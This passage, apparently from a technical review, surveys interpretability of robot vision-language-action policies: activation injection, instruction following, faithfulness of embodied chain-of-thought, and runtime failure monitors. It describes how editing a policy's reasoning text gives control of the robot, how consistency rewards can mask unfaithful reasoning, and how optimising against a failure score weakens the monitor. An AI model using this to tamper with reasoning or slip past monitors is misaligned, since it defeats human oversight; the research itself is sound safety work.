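For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the last column compares the gripper's velocities instead of the commands, so it can't be compared directly with the column before it. For SmolVLA, the researchers classified whole episodes and had no category for near-ties.

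Movements unrelated to either task would score about 50 percent, because they would resemble task A about as often as task B. The rates for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 therefore mean the injection stopped the robot from completing task B without reliably making it perform task A.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. When the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl but the injected activations came from a block-stacking task, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 runs. When the two tasks were swapped, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without injection, it never performed the wrong task.

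They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper and released there. If another block was there, the arm picked that up instead. They conclude that the injected activations encode a movement to fixed coordinates in the workspace, not the concept of a task, and that this explains why such policies fail when objects move by a few centimetres.

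### Replayed activations or replayed commands

The conclusion depends on where the injection takes place. After the last layer of π0.5's expert, only the readout remains, which turns each activation into the velocity $v$ for one denoising step. In the recorded run, the expert starts from noise $\epsilon_A$ and adds up $K$ small steps of size $\delta$:

$$a_A = \epsilon_A + \delta \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k^A$$

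Injection replaces every velocity with the recorded one, so the new run, which starts from noise $\epsilon_B$, produces

$$a_{\text{inj}} = \epsilon_B + \delta \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k^A = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A) .$$

This result does not depend on the current camera image. Grant and colleagues give the same formula in an appendix, and they confirmed in simulation that the policy outputs exactly task A's action when the noise matches. They matched the noise on the UR10e but not in the main simulations.

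The 99.6 percent on π0.5 is therefore close to what you would get by recording the motor commands and playing them back. Replayed commands would also send the arm to the object's old position. The experiment can't distinguish a task concept from coordinates, because even if the injected activations contained a concept, no later layer could use the image to find the object.

The more informative result on the UR10e is that the policy reached the displaced object without injection. So π0.5 can adjust to a shift of this size, and the 50 out of 50 result reflects the recorded activations rather than how the policy normally finds objects. After the injected sequence ended, the arm repeated fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions. This was the one sign that the policy itself had memorised positions, though the injection had left the arm in an unusual situation.

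Random directions of the same size as the injected activations gave an override rate of 45.5 percent over 200 simulated episodes, so a large disturbance alone doesn't produce task A's movements. But the injected activations may still be playing back commands, because the controls don't rule that out.

In another control, with 54 runs per condition, injecting task A's activations in the recorded order gave an override rate of 100 percent, and injecting them in shuffled order gave 87.0 percent. Three other fine-tuned versions of π0.5 scored between 70 and 83 percent with shuffled steps and 1.9 percent without injection. A high rate can therefore mean little more than that the arm moves in roughly the right direction. Comparing the shapes of whole paths is a stricter test, and by that measure the injected path was closer to task A's in 87.0 percent of 338 episodes.

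Grant and colleagues also mixed recorded and live activations in different proportions. At one-quarter strength, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, and at half strength 34 did. But the average cosine with task A's actions was higher at half strength (0.71) than at full strength (0.55). The formula above suggests this is because the expert cannot remove the mismatched noise under full replacement but can correct some of it with a mixture.

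### Models that resist, and separate pathways

Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low override rate to its architecture, in which the expert's layers alternate between attending to the vision-language part and to the action tokens. A simpler explanation is that the intervention was weaker, because they could replace only the MLPs' contributions in SmolVLA, as in the SAE tests. SmolVLA's 52.1 percent is therefore not comparable with π0.5's 99.6 percent.

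The SmolVLA result also averages over two interventions. Injecting activations into the expert gave an override rate of 78.6 percent and tended to send the arm to the wrong place. Injecting them into the vision-language part gave a rate of 25.6 percent and tended to make the arm stall. The researchers infer that the vision-language part selects the goal and the expert generates the movement.

A useful test for a task concept has to leave some positions unpatched, so that later layers can combine the injected information with the new scene. If a patch replaces every position in a layer of a single-stack model such as OpenVLA-OFT, all later layers compute what they computed during task A, no matter how early that layer is.

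Grant and colleagues tested goal selection this way. In scenes with several possible goals, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, then edited activations only at the instruction positions in π0.5's vision-language part. The robot completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes with the filler alone, and in 113 when they added a single direction at layer 2. It succeeded in 6 with a random direction and 139 with the real instruction. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not on OpenVLA-OFT. Early layers therefore contain a signal that selects a goal. Because the recorded activations came from the same scene, the test doesn't show whether the robot would find the object in a new place.

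### First the object, then its location

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) answers that question by patching activations between scenes in which two objects have swapped places. In one example, the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The patched-in activations come from a run in which the banana is on the left and the instruction asks for the banana, so the target is on the left in both runs. If the patch transfers the target's location, the arm should still reach to the left, but if it transfers the identity "banana", the arm should reach to the right.

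The study measures how far a patch moves the predicted path towards the one the robot would take if the instruction named the other object in the same scene. If $m$ is the change that the patch makes to the path and $d$ is the change that the other instruction makes, the score is

$$E = \frac{m^\top d}{\lVert d \rVert^2} .$$

A value of 0 means no shift towards the other object and 1 a complete one.

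In π0.5 and two other policies, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, patching the noun in early layers redirected the arm to the banana's position in the current scene. A recorded movement to the left could not have done this, so early layers represent which object to pick up, independently of where it is. In the later layers that feed the expert, patches to the text, the noun or the image in this comparison had almost no effect, with $E$ between −0.05 and 0.05. When the target's location differed between the two runs, patches in the same layers gave $E$ of 0.42 to 0.88, so the activations specify a location by this stage.

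The expert gets this location through only a few layers. In π0.5, replacing what it receives from three neighbouring layers shifted the path by more than 70 percent. In 100 trials on a real robot, a version of π0.5 whose expert could attend only to layers 14 to 16 succeeded 67 times, compared with 64 for the unmodified policy.

These results support part of Grant and colleagues' conclusion, because late activations encode where to go. But π0.5 computes that location from the current image and an earlier representation of the object. The evidence covers only the first moment of each episode, for 13 pairs of objects in two positions. The same study notes that the late signal might be a plan for a particular movement instead of a coordinate.

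### Instructions that are encoded but not followed

Grant and colleagues found that a linear probe on the late layers identified the type of prompt with more than 99 percent accuracy in every language-capable policy. To test whether the robot also acts on the instruction, they removed it and measured how often the robot still completed the task. The scene largely reveals the goal in the LIBERO Object tasks, while the Goal tasks use one scene that allows many goals. The table gives success rates in percent.

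| Policy | Object, with instruction | Object, without | Goal, with instruction | Goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 | 0.0 | – | – |

The researchers conclude that four of the five architectures rely less on language than on vision when the scene already shows the goal. SmolVLA seems to be the exception on LIBERO, although another version of it kept an 82 percent success rate without instructions on easy tasks from a different benchmark, MetaWorld. The conclusion fits OpenVLA-OFT well, but π0.5 lost almost two thirds of its successes, so it needed something from the prompt.

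An empty prompt also tests only whether a policy can work without language. Testing whether the policy follows the instruction over its other inputs requires making them conflict. When the instruction named the wrong object in the Object tasks, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60 to 90 percent of runs and GR00T N1.5 in 50 percent. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

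Jiang and colleagues found that both simulated and real robots mostly went for the original object when the instruction named another. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8 percent of trials and the requested one in 10.8 percent. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2 and 4.2 percent. On the simulated Goal tasks, π0.5's success fell from 98.0 to 81.5 percent with random nouns and to 11.7 percent with random, unrelated sentences. The instruction therefore affects these policies even when it doesn't determine which object they pick up.

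The training data help explain this. If each scene nearly always comes with the same task, a policy can learn the right movement from the image alone. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without instructions, and it succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for the same design trained with instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), policies given a new instruction in a familiar scene grasped at both the requested object and the one from the trained task.

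A policy can also respond to a word without using its meaning. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged scenes so that an object's colour no longer predicted its position. GR00T N1.6 followed every spatial instruction but only 5 percent of those that identified the object by its meaning, where chance was 50 percent. It had learned to move down in response to the word "red", wherever the red object was. An intervention on that word would show a strong causal effect even though the robot would still reach for the wrong object.

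### Changes inside the expert

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the effect of language inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered instructions by using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming objects absent from the scene, or deleting the text. They then patched activations from the run with the correct instruction into the run with the altered one, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the flow-matching loss $\mathcal{M}$.

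Because each patch needs its own run, they first estimated the effects with *attribution patching*, which uses the gradient of the loss:

$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) \approx \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} \mathcal{M}$$

For GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of the real patches on selected layers. The shortcut is unreliable for π0.5, where the correlation was 0.09 and the two methods disagreed on the sign of the effect with reversed directions.

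In GR00T N1.7, language had most of its effect in the first third of the expert's layers. Reversing a direction in the instruction had some of the largest effects on the predicted action but barely changed the overall arrangement of the activations, so a search for large activation changes would have missed it. Naming an absent object had no more effect than using a synonym.

Wulff and Cangelosi consider their results compatible with Grant and colleagues', since an instruction can change an action without determining whether the task succeeds. But they ran no closed-loop rollouts themselves, and they always compared the predictions with the original demonstration. A policy that correctly followed "right" instead of "left" would also differ from that demonstration, so the comparison can show that language has an effect but not whether the effect is appropriate.

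### Used but overruled

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that a robot policy can use information that a probe can find, yet fail to act on it because a stronger influence overrides it. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies almost always went to the place where the requested object had been during training. π0.5 usually did the same, even though attention from the object's name in the instruction followed the object to its new position.

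In π0.5, the instruction can influence the action in two ways. Image positions can read it and pass on the location of the named object, or the action positions can read it directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, over 200 episodes per condition:

| Condition | Gripper closed on the moved object |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Image positions can't read the instruction | 0 |
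| Action positions can't read the instruction | 64 |

General damage from the blocking might partly explain the fall to zero. It explains the rise to 64 less well, because damage would rarely make a robot better at finding a moved object. With the direct route blocked and the objects in their usual places, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes, so the direct route is almost unnecessary in familiar scenes. When the object has been moved, that route pulls the arm to the old position.

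This is better evidence for memorised positions than the injection experiments, since it shows what the policy does with its own activations. It also shows that memorised positions explain only part of the policy's behaviour. In another set of scenes, π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 percent of those that had moved 20 to 30, and 24 percent of those that had moved farther. The UR10e's success with an object moved 10 to 15 centimetres fits this pattern.

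When the instruction names a different object in an unchanged scene, Zhang and colleagues find that π0.5 usually moves the arm to where the requested object was in training, whereas Jiang and colleagues find that the arm goes to the original object. Different versions of the model could explain the disagreement, or the choice of scenes could, because the original object may be where the requested one was in training.

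To use the two routes for control, Zhang and colleagues measure how blocking each one changes the velocity $v$ at every denoising step. They call the contribution of the image route $v_g$ and that of the direct route $v_d$, and replace the velocity with

$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d .$$

On LIBERO Object tasks with moved targets, this raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and the task success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. The researchers chose the factor of 5 using some of the evaluation's starting positions, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

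The correction didn't help with a bottle of BBQ sauce. Attention from its name was barely stronger on the bottle than on other objects, so the correction had no reliable location to amplify. Jiang and colleagues had seen the same problem in π0.5. When they changed the instruction from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up.

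## Robot policies that write out their reasoning

π0.5's motor commands didn't name the tomato sauce it was heading for, but some robot policies do output such a name. Before they move, they generate a short text about the objects in view, the plan and the next step. Language models often write a similar text, a *chain of thought*, before they answer a question. The robot version, an *embodied chain of thought*, gives motor commands a readable companion, and in some systems a person can also rewrite it.

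### Learning to write before moving

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with OpenVLA. Before the action tokens, the policy generates six items in a fixed order: a rephrasing of the task, a plan, the current sub-task, a movement such as "move left", the gripper's position in the image, and the name and location of each object. Each step takes about 350 tokens, compared with 7 for OpenVLA.

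Robot demonstrations don't come with such text, so the researchers had other models write it for 2.5 million recorded steps. An object detector located the objects, and a program converted the arm's recorded motion over the next four steps into one of 729 movement phrases. Gemini, a language model, then used these phrases to write the plan and a brief reason for each movement. The policy therefore learns from explanations that a language model wrote after a human operator had made the movements.

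Writing out its reasoning raised the policy's success rate on a real robot to 66 percent, from 44 percent for OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations. With an unfamiliar camera angle, the rate rose from 30 to 64 percent. A version that wrote only about sub-tasks reached 48 percent in both settings, so much of the gain came from writing about objects, positions and movements.

### Where the text enters the action

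If $o$ is the camera image, $q$ the instruction, $r$ the text and $a$ the action, these policies compute

$$\pi(r, a \mid o, q) = \pi(r \mid o, q)\;\pi(a \mid r, o, q) .$$

Zawalski and colleagues' policy generates text and action tokens in one sequence, and each action token can depend on all the text before it. DeepThinkVLA (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts from π0-FAST and also generates its text one token at a time, but then computes a whole chunk of actions in a single pass. The policy in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on π0 and passes the current text plan to its action expert.

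In all three, the action also depends on the image $o$ and the instruction $q$, so the formula allows a policy to ignore $r$.

### Helpful text and faithful text

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects the process that selects the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to name objects may improve a policy's internal representation of a scene even if the policy never uses the names to choose an action.

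DeepThinkVLA shows how little a success rate reveals about faithfulness. It first imitates annotated demonstrations and then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing the task and, slightly, for formatting the text correctly. On LIBERO it succeeded in 97.0 percent of trials, compared with 93.8 percent for the same design trained without text. Yin and colleagues then changed the simulated arm's joint limits and measured how far success fell:

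| Policy | Drop in success (points) |
|---|---|
| π0-FAST, no text | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA after reinforcement learning | 24.4 |
| The same, with the text masked | 27.7 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that imitation alone produces decorative text and that reinforcement learning connects the text to the action. The last row suggests a weaker connection, because masking the text removed only 3.3 of the 7.6 points gained. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so it favours text that helps the robot succeed, even if the text is false.

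### Checking whether text and trajectory agree

Foutter and colleagues study driving policies that write a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre before they output a path. Under their strict, causal definition of faithfulness, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must make the path turn right, and the policy must not be able to recover the original path directly from the image. Taken literally, this is too strict for a usable planner, since a two-word manoeuvre doesn't describe the curve of the road.

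They therefore use a weaker, behavioural test. For five pairs $(u,v)$, such as justification and path, a judge decides whether $v$ is consistent with $u$, so that $R(u,v)$ is 1 or 0. The whole output passes only if every pair does:

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

They trained a critic called Pinocchio to predict these judgements and used it as a reward, alongside a reward for matching a human driver's path. The table gives the percentage of consistent outputs on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The third column of numbers is for a policy whose reward compares its reasoning with an expert's.

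| Pair | Imitation only | Path reward | Expert-reasoning reward | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and description | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Description and justification | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Manoeuvre and path | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Justification and path | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

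After imitation training, the justification fitted the written manoeuvre 95 percent of the time but fitted the path only 43 percent of the time, so checking the text only for coherence would miss most of the failures. Pinocchio's gain came with little loss of accuracy, as its average path error was about 4 percent larger than that of the policy trained on path reward alone. However, Gemini both supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and scored the final outputs, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular standards. Gemini's judgements had matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the pair.

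Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A policy could compute the path directly from the image and separately write text that matches it. Rewarding consistency could then remove the mismatches that would have alerted a reader, without making the path depend on the text. Their comparison of two versions of Alpamayo, a driving policy from NVIDIA, gives some reason for concern, because in 200 samples reinforcement learning often improved the path even when an annotator found the reasoning unchanged or worse.

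The researchers also added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 images. The policy trained with Pinocchio produced a path that responded to the hazard in 31.8 percent of scenes, but its text also identified the hazard and explained the response in only 7.6 percent. Alpamayo scored 4.6 percent on this joint measure. The difference is five scenes against three, too few to support a claim that faithful reasoning generalises better. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, but its path steered without slowing down. All these tests compare predicted paths that no car drove.

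### Rewriting the text

Changing a policy's written reasoning can directly test whether that reasoning affects its actions. Zawalski and colleagues let a person interrupt their robot once per run with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT revised the policy's reasoning to reflect the remark, and the policy kept the revised text for five steps. Its success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 percent. OpenVLA gained less when it received such remarks as part of its instruction.

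Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on DeepThinkVLA in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They replaced the object names in the instruction, the reasoning text or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". They used the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, which share a scene that doesn't reveal the goal. Each row of the table covers 600 episodes.

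| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Generated from it | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Generated from it | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Generated from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction. Supplying the correct text recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success, and all ten tasks improved, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. Only the text still named the original goal, so its content must have influenced the robot's actions.

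It was not the only influence, though. Success remained 38.0 points below normal. Before the run, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The policy probably also takes the object's name directly from the instruction, but the conflict between the two texts could also lower success. So could the insertion method, which duplicated the markers around the text. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of adding a correct text from that of removing a wrong one.

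The second row matters most for predicting the robot's behaviour from its text. When the text contained wrong names, the robot still completed the commanded task in about three quarters of episodes, contradicting its text. This result may understate the text's influence, because most of the substituted names referred to objects absent from the scene, and that kind of change affected other policies least in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Substituting the name of another object on the table might mislead the robot more often.

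Editing the reasoning text can worsen a robot's behaviour as well as correct it, so anyone who can change the text after it is generated and before the robot acts gains some control of the robot. How much control depends on the policy and the task. Trinh and colleagues cite a study in which another policy, GraspVLA, was given reasoning that described a different task from its instruction. It carried out the task in the reasoning in 94.2 percent of trials and never the one in the instruction. For DeepThinkVLA, replacing names in the text lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points on the other three LIBERO task sets, where the scene reveals more of the goal.

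### Cutting the text short

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measure dependence without writing any new text. They stop the policy after $i$ of its reasoning steps, force it to output an action $A_i$, and compare this with the action $A$ that follows the full text:

$$\mathrm{AF}_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

Suppose the full text produces a movement of (2, 0, −1) centimetres, and stopping after the plan produces (0.5, 0, −1). The score is 1.5, so the later steps changed the action. If stopping after the movement phrase also produces (2, 0, −1), the score is 0, and the text after that phrase had no effect on this action.

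Duan and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of faithfulness, but it only shows that the action changes when text is missing. They fine-tuned their policy only on complete texts, so an incomplete one may confuse it. Low scores are more informative. With no reasoning at all, the score was low, so the action was already close to the final action. They suggest that the policy falls back on what it learned as an ordinary OpenVLA model, before it learned to write out its reasoning.

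### Text that is old, optional or absent

Generating the full text took about 5 seconds per action on Duan and colleagues' hardware. Much of this work is redundant, since only 8.4 percent of the plan changes from one step to the next. Their method generates all the reasoning steps and the action in parallel, each conditioned on the text from the previous time step. On LIBERO, this cut the time per action to 2.2 seconds and raised the success rate from 70.3 to 80.0 percent. A faster variant, which sends the action without waiting for the new text to finish, took 0.7 seconds per action and succeeded 77.5 percent of the time.

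The newest text a person sees on the screen did not influence the robot's current movement and can affect only later ones. If an object has just slipped, the robot may be acting on a description from before the slip. An overseer would need to see the stored text that the action used and how old it was. The faster variant also generally had lower dependence scores.

Other policies drop the text at run time. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) randomly left the text out during training so that the policy could act with or without it. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, this policy succeeded 89.4 percent of the time without writing out its reasoning, compared with 90.8 percent for a policy that always did. Adding meaningless tokens instead of reasoning reduced success, so the benefit doesn't come from extra computation. Chen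 and colleagues conclude that learning to produce the text improves the policy's internal representations.

Whether a policy's written reasoning helps can depend on the task. Switching the text back on did not help this policy on LIBERO-90, so the text would be only commentary there. It did help on more varied tasks with a real robot, where the policy more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle without it.

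ERVLA, the policy in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), is trained with reasoning text, but its action expert works without any at run time. This leaves no text to inspect, and text requested after a movement could not have influenced it. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies cameras, lighting and layouts, ERVLA reached 86.9 percent, compared with 70.8 percent when trained without reasoning text.

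The same study tested which kinds of text improve control, using a simpler model that writes before it acts. On VLABench, a harder benchmark, the model without text succeeded 19.0 percent of the time. Movement phrases raised success by 4.1 points, while goal descriptions alone lowered it by 1.2 points and explanations alone by 1.0. Goal descriptions and explanations are the parts an overseer would most want to read, but neither improved control by itself, although explanations helped a little when combined with movement phrases.

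### What an overseer can use

The text is most useful when the policy computes its action from the current text and experiments have shown that editing the text changes the movement. Zawalski and colleagues' policy and DeepThinkVLA meet both conditions. When Zawalski and colleagues' robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its text had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver, so a person could diagnose the failure and correct the label. But a correct label would not have guaranteed the right movement, because the image and the instruction also affect the action directly. Zawalski and colleagues warn that their policy can write one plan and carry out another, though they found that text and action usually agreed.

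Driving policies such as Alpamayo also feed their reasoning text to the component that computes the path. Scores for how well the text matches the path can't show how much the path depends on the text, so an overseer should not assume that the text affects the path until someone has edited the text and seen the path change.

Wu and colleagues use the text differently, as a specification the action has to meet. On familiar tasks, their policy's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. Their method samples ten candidate action sequences, simulates each one, and has GPT-4o check whether the final image fulfils the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes. This raised success by up to 15 points on new combinations of familiar tasks. The method can work even if the text had no influence on the movement, but it can't correct a wrong plan or succeed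 when none of the ten candidates fulfils the plan. It also needs an accurate prediction of each outcome. Wu and colleagues got their predictions from the same simulator in which they ran the robot, but a physical robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings.

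## Monitoring a robot policy while it acts

Researchers can study a policy's activations after a run has ended, but a monitor meant to prevent damage has to detect problems during the run. A filter can check a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, while a robot's movements take effect as they happen, and some of the results, such as a broken plate, can't be undone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes failures in deployment as costly, hard to diagnose and often irreversible.

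A monitor has little time to check a policy's actions. The policy takes in a camera image, computes a chunk of actions, executes some or all of it and starts again. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, measured 67 milliseconds for π0.5 to compute one chunk. A check that finishes before the chunk begins can prevent the movement. If the check takes 2.3 seconds while the arm moves at 20 centimetres per second, the arm will have travelled 46 centimetres by the time the check finishes.

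### Estimating progress from activations

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, built a very fast monitor from a linear probe. They ran successful demonstrations through π0.5 and averaged the vision-language part's activations over all tokens, which gives one vector $z_t$ per time step. The probe learns to predict how much of the task remains:

$$\zeta_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}, \qquad \hat\zeta_t = w^\top z_t + b$$

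Here $T$ is the length of the demonstration, so the label falls from 1 to 0 and nobody has to annotate anything. During a run, the monitor compares the estimate with the schedule of an average successful run, whose length is $\mu$:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\Big)$$

It raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Being ahead of schedule never triggers one.

Suppose an average run takes 200 steps and the threshold is 0.25. The robot should put a knife in a bowl, but at step 40 the gripper closes beside the handle and the arm stalls. The probe's estimate stays at 0.8. The schedule also gives 0.8 at that step, so the score is 0. At step 60 the schedule gives 0.7 and the score is 0.1. The score passes 0.25 only after step 90. A complete stall therefore takes $\delta\mu$ steps to trigger an alarm, here 50. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but flags more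 runs that are merely slow. A run that proceeds steadily and succeeds after 300 steps has a score of $t/200 - t/300$, which reaches 0.25 at step 150.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 demonstrations of six simulated tasks and tested it on 600 runs, half of which failed. They compared it with SAFE and Robometer. SAFE is a small network that also takes the policy's activations as input but learns from both failed and successful runs. Its MLP version scores each step separately and adds up the scores, while its LSTM version keeps a memory of earlier steps. Robometer is a vision-language model with four billion parameters, trained on robot videos to estimate progress. AUROC is the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

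| Monitor | Time per check (ms) | AUROC | AUROC, new tasks | Failures caught at 5% false alarms | Mean detection time (share of run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.026 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 64% | 0.60 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.12 | 0.930 | 0.896 | 77% | 0.75 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.18 | 0.923 | 0.859 | 72% | 0.53 |
| Robometer | 550 | 0.779 | – | 33% | 0.67 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 550 | 0.922 | – | 72% | 0.56 |

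The probe comes close to SAFE without learning from any failed runs, which matters because collecting failures on a real robot is slow and can cause damage. Its speed advantage over Robometer is meaningful, but its advantage over SAFE has little practical value because both methods add almost nothing to the 67 milliseconds π0.5 already takes. However, the probe missed more than a third of failures, and by the halfway point of a run it had caught only 19 percent, compared with 37 percent for SAFE-LSTM. It was also worse at separating good from bad moments within runs, with an AUROC of 0.788 against SAFE-MLP's 0.894, as expected from its built-in delay.

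The score $s_t$ partly reflects elapsed time. Even if the probe returned the same number for every image, $s_t$ would rise with time, and longer runs would reach higher maxima. If successful runs end early and failed runs continue to the time limit, counting steps would be enough to separate many failures from successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't include a step-count baseline, so we can't tell how much the activations add.

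Not all of the signal comes from the policy. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model without robot training that π0.5 started from. That probe reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the π0.5 probe in the same test. A monitor that only checks whether the camera image looks unusual scored 0.881 on the tasks it was trained on, but 0.667 on new ones. The policy's activations seem to help most with new tasks. Those tasks were new only to the monitor, though, because π0.5 had trained on them.

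Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on a real arm, with six tasks and 20 runs of each. They report an average per-step AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for fine-tuned Robometer, but the plain mean of the probe's six task scores is only 0.72. Its lowest score was 0.26, worse than guessing, on pouring coffee beans. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans are too small in the image to change the activations much. But probes trained without the pouring task scored 0.84 on it, and each task had only ten failures, so these numbers are probably unstable.

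### Learning when a run went wrong

SAFE-LSTM treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the many steps before anything went wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same labels, one per run, but let the network find the bad moment itself. For each pair of a failed run $f$ and a successful run $g$, the loss compares only their highest scores:

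$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} = \max\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{f} + \max_t s_t^{g}\Big)$$

If the failed run has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7, the successful run's highest score is 0.3, and the margin $m$ is 1, then the loss is 0.4. Training reduces the loss by raising the 0.9 and lowering the 0.3, without pushing up the scores of early steps where nothing has gone wrong yet. A second loss treats the sharpest rise, here from 0.2 to 0.9, as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

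The estimated starting points were close to those that GPT-5.2 marked on the videos. For OpenVLA, they averaged 41.7 and 40.1 percent of the way through the run, respectively. Four human raters agreed with GPT-5.2's marks in 90.7 percent of their ratings. The alarms for detected failures came before the marked start by 2 to 8 percent of the run's length. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after the marked start in three of four settings, in one case by 27 percent of the run's length.

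Developers can also use the same score to choose actions. When π0 generated several action chunks and the robot executed the one with the lowest failure score, the success rate rose from 83.4 to 87.4 percent. Choosing actions this way will probably make the score a worse monitor, because the selection also favours bad actions that the detector misses.

### Scoring an action before the robot executes it

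ReAP monitors the policy using camera images and proposed actions, without the policy's activations. Its detector compresses DINOv2 features of the camera image into a vector $z_t$ and computes a risk between 0 and 1 from it. A second network uses $z_t$ and the proposed actions to predict what the vector will be after the next $H$ steps. The detector's frozen last layer then computes the risk of that predicted state. An alarm sounds if either the current or the predicted risk crosses its threshold. The second network is a small world model, so its forecasts can be wrong even when $z_t$ encodes the current state well.

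The forecast depends on the proposed actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm) fell from 0.764 to 0.665. The system looks only ten steps ahead for most policies and one for OpenVLA, and it adds about 14 milliseconds to the policy's own computation time. In the real-robot tests it only recorded its alarms, so nobody has yet shown that they would have prevented a failure.

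Their comparison of ReAP with SAFE depends on the failure label used to train SAFE-MLP. They trained both detectors with a label that rises steadily over the run. When they instead set SAFE-MLP's label to 1 throughout, it had higher balanced accuracy than ReAP on OpenVLA (0.797 against 0.770), but its alarms came near the very end of the run, so ReAP's advantage is that it warns early.

### Asking a vision-language model to watch

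Agia's system, Sentinel, detects two kinds of failure separately. In the first, a policy behaves erratically, such as by planning to pass an obstacle on the left and then, a moment later, on the right. Successive action chunks overlap in time, so a fast detector can measure how much the new actions differ from the earlier ones and add up the differences. A policy can also stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place without any inconsistency. To detect these failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, based on the video, a description of the task and the elapsed time.

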